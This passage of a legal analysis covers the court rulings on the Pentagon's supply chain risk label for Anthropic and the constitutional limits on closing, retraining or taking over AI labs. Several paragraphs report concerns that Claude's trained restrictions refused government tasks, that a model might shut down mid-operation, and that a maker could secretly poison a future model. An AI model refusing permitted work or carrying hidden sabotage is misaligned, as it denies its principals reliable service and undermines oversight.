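| Government actions under review | The president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 act |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
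| Evidence of a risk | No sign that Anthropic would sabotage its models | Ample, because Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government tasks |
| First Amendment | Retaliation for public criticism | No retaliation, because the cause was a refused contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
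| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims | The designation stands |

### Why the judges disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Lin interpreted section 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as a hostile supplier hiding malicious code, and held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The 2018 act covers "any person" and adds the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Under that language, a model trained to refuse certain tasks could be a risk even if its maker meant no harm. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic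 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The judges also drew different conclusions from the record. Katsas noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing work for government users. Lin pointed out that in one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Katsas thought the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin noted that the company had done nothing to stop the operation and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

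Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a battle. The company gave Lin evidence that it cannot reach a model once the model is running on Pentagon systems, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin found no reason to think it would. But her finding does not fully address Katsas's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model could refuse an order because of its training, even if no one at Anthropic interfered with it. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, which should catch many such refusals but probably not all.

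The two courts disagreed most sharply about motive. To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took harmful action against it, and that the speech was a cause of that action. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the government had harmed the company.

Both judges looked to the peaceful years before 2026 to decide what caused the Pentagon to act. According to the passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon had long tolerated Anthropic's opinions and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin reasoned that the cause was the argument becoming public, since the Pentagon had long tolerated the contract terms. She quoted Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".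 Katsas thought such language was seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official action was lawful.

The burden of proof also mattered. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Under the test Lin used, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions anyway.

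Katsas better explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. Hegseth had decided that every AI contract must allow any lawful use, and Anthropic would not agree. But Lin better explains why the government went much further. A customer who cannot agree on terms does not need to stop NASA from using the product, or to forbid a company that sells boots to the Army from using it for bookkeeping. The government's lawyers would not defend that last restriction. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, says they told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

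These rulings would help a lab only if the government singled it out. A statute that closed every private lab would be hard to challenge as retaliation, because it would also close labs that had not criticized the government. An order closing one lab a day after its chief executive criticized the president would be much easier to challenge.

### Henderson's dissent and the appeals

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit, concluding that the 2018 act did not authorize the Pentagon's action. She therefore did not need to decide the First Amendment claim, as Reason notes. If her view prevails, Anthropic will win without a ruling on its constitutional rights, and Congress could change the result by amending the act.

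On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in November. The government has also appealed Lin's preliminary order of March, but in August that appeal was on hold in the Ninth Circuit while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

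For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including systems that contractors build for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business from the president's ban and from Hegseth's order to contractors, but it does not require any agency to buy Claude.

### A hearing before the government closes a lab

The two courts also disagreed about procedural due process, the right to notice and a hearing. That right could matter more to a lab facing closure than it did to Anthropic, which lost some customers but kept its business. Courts decide how much procedure the government owes by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits before getting a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against him because he could respond in writing beforehand and have a full hearing later. Judges weigh three factors:

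- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the procedures used will produce a mistake, and how much better procedures would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of better procedures

Suppose the Energy Department orders a lab to stop training and move its weights to a federal site. Officials believe the lab's next model could help someone design a virus and would be easy to steal.

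The lab's interest is very strong because the order in this example would take its property and end its main business. Lin thought Anthropic deserved a hearing because the government had damaged its reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal contracts. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company sell its wind farm projects near a Navy training site. The court held that even in a national security case, the company should have been able to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property.

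The risk of a mistake is also high, because officials would be judging the abilities of a model that might not be finished and that the lab knew much more about. For example, the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely. Lin called this a "core misunderstanding" that the company could easily have corrected if anyone had asked. A summary of the evidence and a few days to reply in writing might be enough to expose such an error, so the lab would not need a full trial.

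The government's best argument would be urgency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago inspectors seize 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards if they were wrong. More recently, courts have let the government freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning so the group cannot move it. A lab that knew officials were coming could send a copy of its weights abroad. But Lin found no emergency in Anthropic's case, and the government's conduct supports her finding. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and its negotiator was still trying to make a deal.

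Under these factors, the timing of the hearing probably depends on the part of the order. Officials could make the lab switch off its chips immediately and hold a hearing within days, since the lab can switch them on again if it wins. They should normally hold the hearing before giving the lab's weights and training code to engineers from other companies, because that can't be undone. In the meantime a judge could order the lab not to copy or move anything.

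The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives officials more freedom to act before giving notice. The 2018 act normally requires notice first but lets an agency delay it for an urgent national security reason, and Katsas accepted the delay. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's petition challenges this part of the decision too. If the ruling stands, Congress could put a similar urgency clause in an AI statute, though the government would still have to offer a real hearing afterwards.

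A lab might win on procedure and still remain closed. In August 2026 the same appeals court held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before labeling it a Chinese military company. As Lin noted, the court sent the case back to the Pentagon but left the label in place.

Congress could avoid individual hearings by passing a general rule. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld an order that raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent. The owners had no right to individual hearings, it held, because the order affected many people and did not depend on facts about any single owner. The same reasoning would apply to a ban on private training above a computing threshold. An agency would owe a hearing only if it had to decide something about a particular lab, such as whether the lab had broken the rule. Only a few labs train frontier models, so they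 would argue that the ban was really an order about them. They would probably lose unless Congress had relied on evidence about individual companies.

### No general right to run a lab

Labs might also argue that closing a lawful business violates substantive due process, which protects some liberties from government interference even when the procedure is fair. Since the 1930s, this doctrine has given businesses very little protection.

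In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week, because it interfered with the freedom of bakers and their employers to make contracts. For about three decades the Court used similar reasoning to strike down other economic laws. It abandoned that approach in 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage for women, and has since asked only whether an economic law has a rational basis.

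*Ferguson v. Skrupa* (1963) shows how little that test requires. Kansas had made it a crime for anyone except a lawyer to run a business helping people pay off their debts, which forced Skrupa to close his. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law and said that legislatures, not courts, should decide whether such a business was useful. A ban on training frontier models would have a much more obvious justification, since many of the people who build them say they are dangerous.

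The Court has even upheld a monopoly. In 1869 Louisiana gave one company the exclusive right to run slaughterhouses in and around New Orleans for 25 years. Other butchers, who had to use its buildings and pay its fees, sued and lost 5–4 in the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873). The Court stressed that the butchers could still practice their trade, which private labs could not do if a federal project excluded them completely. But modern courts would probably uphold a complete exclusion if it were rationally related to safety.

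Some judges want to give economic liberty more protection. In 2013 a federal appeals court sided with Louisiana monks who wanted to sell wooden caskets, because the state's rule allowing only funeral directors to sell them did nothing except protect the funeral directors from competition. A lab could use that case if a monopoly seemed to exist only to enrich the government or its chosen contractor. But the lab would almost certainly lose if the statute included a plausible safety reason.

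Courts take the freedom to follow an occupation seriously when deciding whether someone is entitled to a hearing. If the government publicly brands a researcher a security risk and no employer in the field will hire her, she may be entitled to a chance to clear her name. That does not give her a right to keep building frontier models if Congress bans everyone from building them.

### Ordering a lab to retrain its model

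Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. If he had, Anthropic could have argued that he was forcing it to speak. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, argues that the Pentagon's demand would have required Anthropic to build new Claude models that would take part in mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. He relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples if she objected to the message.

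The strength of this argument depends on what the government orders. Lin found that Anthropic's two restrictions on Pentagon use were purely contractual, and that the company had no technical way to enforce them. An order to drop those terms might only require Anthropic to deliver the same model under a different contract. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court unanimously let Congress withhold federal money from universities whose law schools kept military recruiters out. The schools had to send emails and post notices for the recruiters, but the Court considered that incidental to a rule about access. It would probably view a changed contract similarly.

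An order to train a model that no longer refuses certain tasks would demand far more. As Lin explained, Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. Part of that training teaches the model to follow a written set of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Katsas quoted Amodei's statement that the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality" to explain why the Pentagon might worry about the model. A lab could use the same description to argue that training expresses the lab's values.

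The government would reply that a model for selecting targets is a weapon component, and that nobody would mistake its output for Anthropic's opinion. In *303 Creative*, both sides agreed that the designer's websites were expressive, but there is no such agreement about model weights. Özden's argument is therefore plausible but uncertain for a general-purpose language model, and weak for a model that only identifies vehicles in satellite images. It would be strongest against an order to make a public chatbot praise the administration, because the Court has treated compelled political statements with great suspicion since 1943, when it held that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag.

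If a court did find compelled speech, the government would probably face strict scrutiny. National defense is a compelling interest, but Hegseth said that many other vendors had no objection, which would make it hard to show that he needed Anthropic in particular. The government would have a stronger case if only one lab had a model good enough for the job.

A takeover would mostly avoid the compelled speech problem. Once the government had acquired and paid for the weights, its engineers could retrain the model themselves. Anthropic could object to having its staff do the work, but it would have no compelled speech claim over what the government did with its own copy.

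### Laws that name their targets

The Constitution also forbids Congress from passing a "bill of attainder", a law that finds an identifiable person guilty and punishes them without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom a House committee considered subversive. In 1965 it struck down a ban on Communist Party members serving as union officers.

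A law can name a person without being a bill of attainder. After Richard Nixon resigned, Congress passed a law that named him and put his presidential papers and tapes under government control. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1977 because Nixon was a "legitimate class of one", as the only president whose papers were in immediate danger, and because preserving them was not a punishment. To decide whether a law punishes someone, judges ask whether it imposes a burden that legislatures traditionally used as punishment, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether Congress intended to punish.

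This rule would not have helped Anthropic in February 2026, because courts generally apply it only to legislation and the orders came from the president and Hegseth. A statute that transferred "Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind" to a federal project would raise the question directly. Confiscating property and banning people from their occupations were traditional punishments. The government would answer that it chose the three companies because they had the most capable models, and full compensation would support that answer. A statute that closed only Anthropic, passed after speeches about its "radical" politics, would be much more vulnerable.

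Technology companies have usually lost these cases. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, reasoning that Congress was protecting government computers and not punishing anyone. The same court rejected TikTok's claim in 2024, partly because ByteDance could sell the business. An American lab would try to distinguish both cases by pointing out that Kaspersky could keep selling to everyone else and TikTok could continue under a new owner.

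The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule protects corporations, though in 2002 a federal appeals court used it to strike down a New York law aimed at the electric company Con Edison. Congress can avoid most of this litigation by basing a ban on a computing threshold instead of a list of named companies.

### Researchers who want to quit

The Thirteenth Amendment protects a lab's employees but not the company. It forbids "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. The government can order a company to fill a defense contract and fine it for refusing, but it ordinarily cannot make the company's engineers stay to do the work.

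*Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) is the leading case. Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker, signed a contract to work for a year at $12 a month, took a $15 advance and left after about a month. Alabama law treated his leaving without repaying it as evidence that he had intended to cheat his employer, and a court sentenced him to hard labor. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it used the threat of prison to make people work off their debts. Under *Bailey*, Congress could not make it a crime for a researcher to resign from a federal AI project, even if she had signed a five-year contract and received a large bonus.

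The government could make her repay the bonus and could enforce her promises to keep secrets. In 1988 the Court interpreted the federal crime of involuntary servitude to require physical force, legal coercion or the threat of either. Neither losing a high salary nor having nowhere else to do frontier research would qualify. A monopoly could therefore put great pressure on researchers to work for the government without violating the Thirteenth Amendment.

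Officials also have more power over workers who walk out together than over individuals who resign. In 1947 the Court upheld contempt fines against the mine workers' union and its leader for a strike at coal mines under government control. If researchers became federal employees, striking would be a crime, though each could still resign.

The Supreme Court has long recognized exceptions for duties that citizens owe the state. In 1916 it let Florida require able-bodied men to spend six days a year repairing roads. The most important exception is the military draft. When men challenged conscription during the First World War, the Court unanimously rejected the comparison with slavery and held that Congress's power to raise armies includes the power to compel service.

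Congress has even drafted members of particular professions. In 1950, during the Korean War, it authorized a special draft of doctors and dentists, some as old as 50. When a drafted psychiatrist later complained about his duties, the Court refused to supervise how the Army used him. Congress could probably draft machine learning researchers in the same way and assign them to a military AI project, but it would need to pass a new statute, because the general power to draft men expired in 1973.

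It is less clear whether Congress could force researchers to work in a civilian laboratory. In 1944 President Roosevelt asked for a law to let the government assign adults to war jobs, but Congress never passed one, so the courts never ruled on whether it would be constitutional. In 1946 President Truman asked for power to draft striking railroad workers into the Army. The House approved by 306 votes to 13, but the Senate refused after the strike ended. A court might accept a civilian labor draft in a major war. In peacetime, calling researchers soldiers so that they could not quit would look much more like an attempt to evade the Thirteenth Amendment.

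A draft would also miss many of the people the government wanted. The existing registration law covers permanent residents but exempts foreigners on temporary work visas, including many lab researchers. Congress could change the exemption, but those researchers could leave the country first. The Army could order the researchers it did draft to report for work, but it would have trouble proving that one who produced no useful ideas had disobeyed.
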